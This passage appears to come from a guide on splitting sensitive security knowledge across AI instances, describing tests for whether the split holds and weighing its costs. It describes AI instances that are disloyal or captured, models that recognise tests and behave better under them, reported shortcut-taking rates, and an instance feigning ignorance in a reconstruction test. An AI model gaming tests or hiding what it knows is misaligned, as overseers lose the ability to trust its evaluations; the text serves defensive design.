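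Another difference is that Patil and colleagues could write separate harmful and useful questions about the same tables, while a defender's question, such as "which weakness opens every route to the backups?", can be both. No filter can block harmful uses of that question and still answer it for useful ones, so the operator has to decide who may ask it.

### Comparing with one fully informed instance

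The last test compares the divided system with a single instance that has all the facts and does the same defensive jobs. Both versions should use the same model and, as nearly as possible, the same amount of computing. The tester records how many jobs each version completes correctly, how long they take and what they cost. The divided version passes if, on each measure, it is worse than the single instance by no more than a limit the operator set beforehand. Because the single instance needs the complete attack model, this test is safer on a simulated network or a closed case.

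Small comparisons can be misleading. If the undivided version completes 80 of 100 jobs and the divided version completes 70 of another 100, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size takes around 300 jobs per version, though fewer may be enough if both versions do the same jobs.

Cost is best measured per successful job. At $2 an attempt and 80% success, the undivided version costs $2.50 per success. At $5 an attempt and 70% success, the divided version costs about $7.14 per success, before counting any harm from the jobs it got wrong.

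The tester should also compare how far the facts spread with and without the split, because dividing a job can spread them further. El Yagoubi and colleagues found private data in 43.2% of a single agent's final answers, compared with 27.2% for agents working together. The group's figure rose to 68.9% when they also counted messages and shared memory. The comparison is a little unfair, since a single agent has no other agents to message, but a designer who splits a job without controlling the messages may expose the secret to more instances.

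### Stronger models and recognized tests

A design that passes all four tests has passed them only with the model in use at the time. When the operator installs a stronger model, every instance changes at once, and the new model may be able to infer the route from a brief that was safe with the old one. It may also be able to connect old reports that today's best reader can't. The operator therefore needs to repeat the reconstruction and pooling tests with each new model, along with the unbriefed baseline, and should include the stored logs in the pooling test.

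The model may also recognize a test and behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took improper shortcuts in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). Peralice spent a few days on this work, tested only one environment, and calls it very tentative. In contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behavior changes little when they state that they are being tested.

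This matters most for the reconstruction test, where a disloyal instance can answer "I don't know". The audit and the pooling test are harder to cheat because they can use records of real work. For the reconstruction test, the tester can put the question inside an ordinary task, such as writing a handover note, then check whether the instance recognizes it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for checking this. It shows a model transcripts of tests and of real use, and asks which are which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. If the hospital's model can tell the hospital's own tests from real use that well, a clean result is weak evidence that the separation holds.

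### When to change or abandon a design

Most failures require a change. If one brief reveals a step, the designer rewrites it. If two compartments together reveal a route, the designer moves a fact or restricts what one of them may output. If an unbriefed instance can already answer, the operator has to change the model or limit what the instance can do.

Briefs that keep growing are a more serious sign. Instances ask for withheld facts, someone approves each request for a good reason, and after a few months the repairer knows two thirds of the route. This usually means the job needs the combined knowledge, and the operator should give the job to an integrator with stronger assurances. The same applies if the reconstruction test still fails after the designer has removed everything the role can do without.

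The operator should abandon the division if someone can rebuild the route from almost any two compartments, or if the division costs more than the harm it prevents. If divided investigators miss 10 more intrusions a year than a single informed one would, at an average loss of $200,000 each, the division has to prevent at least $2 million a year in expected harm from disloyal or captured instances. An operator who can't make a plausible case for that figure is better off with one informed instance, narrow permissions and a person who reads its work.
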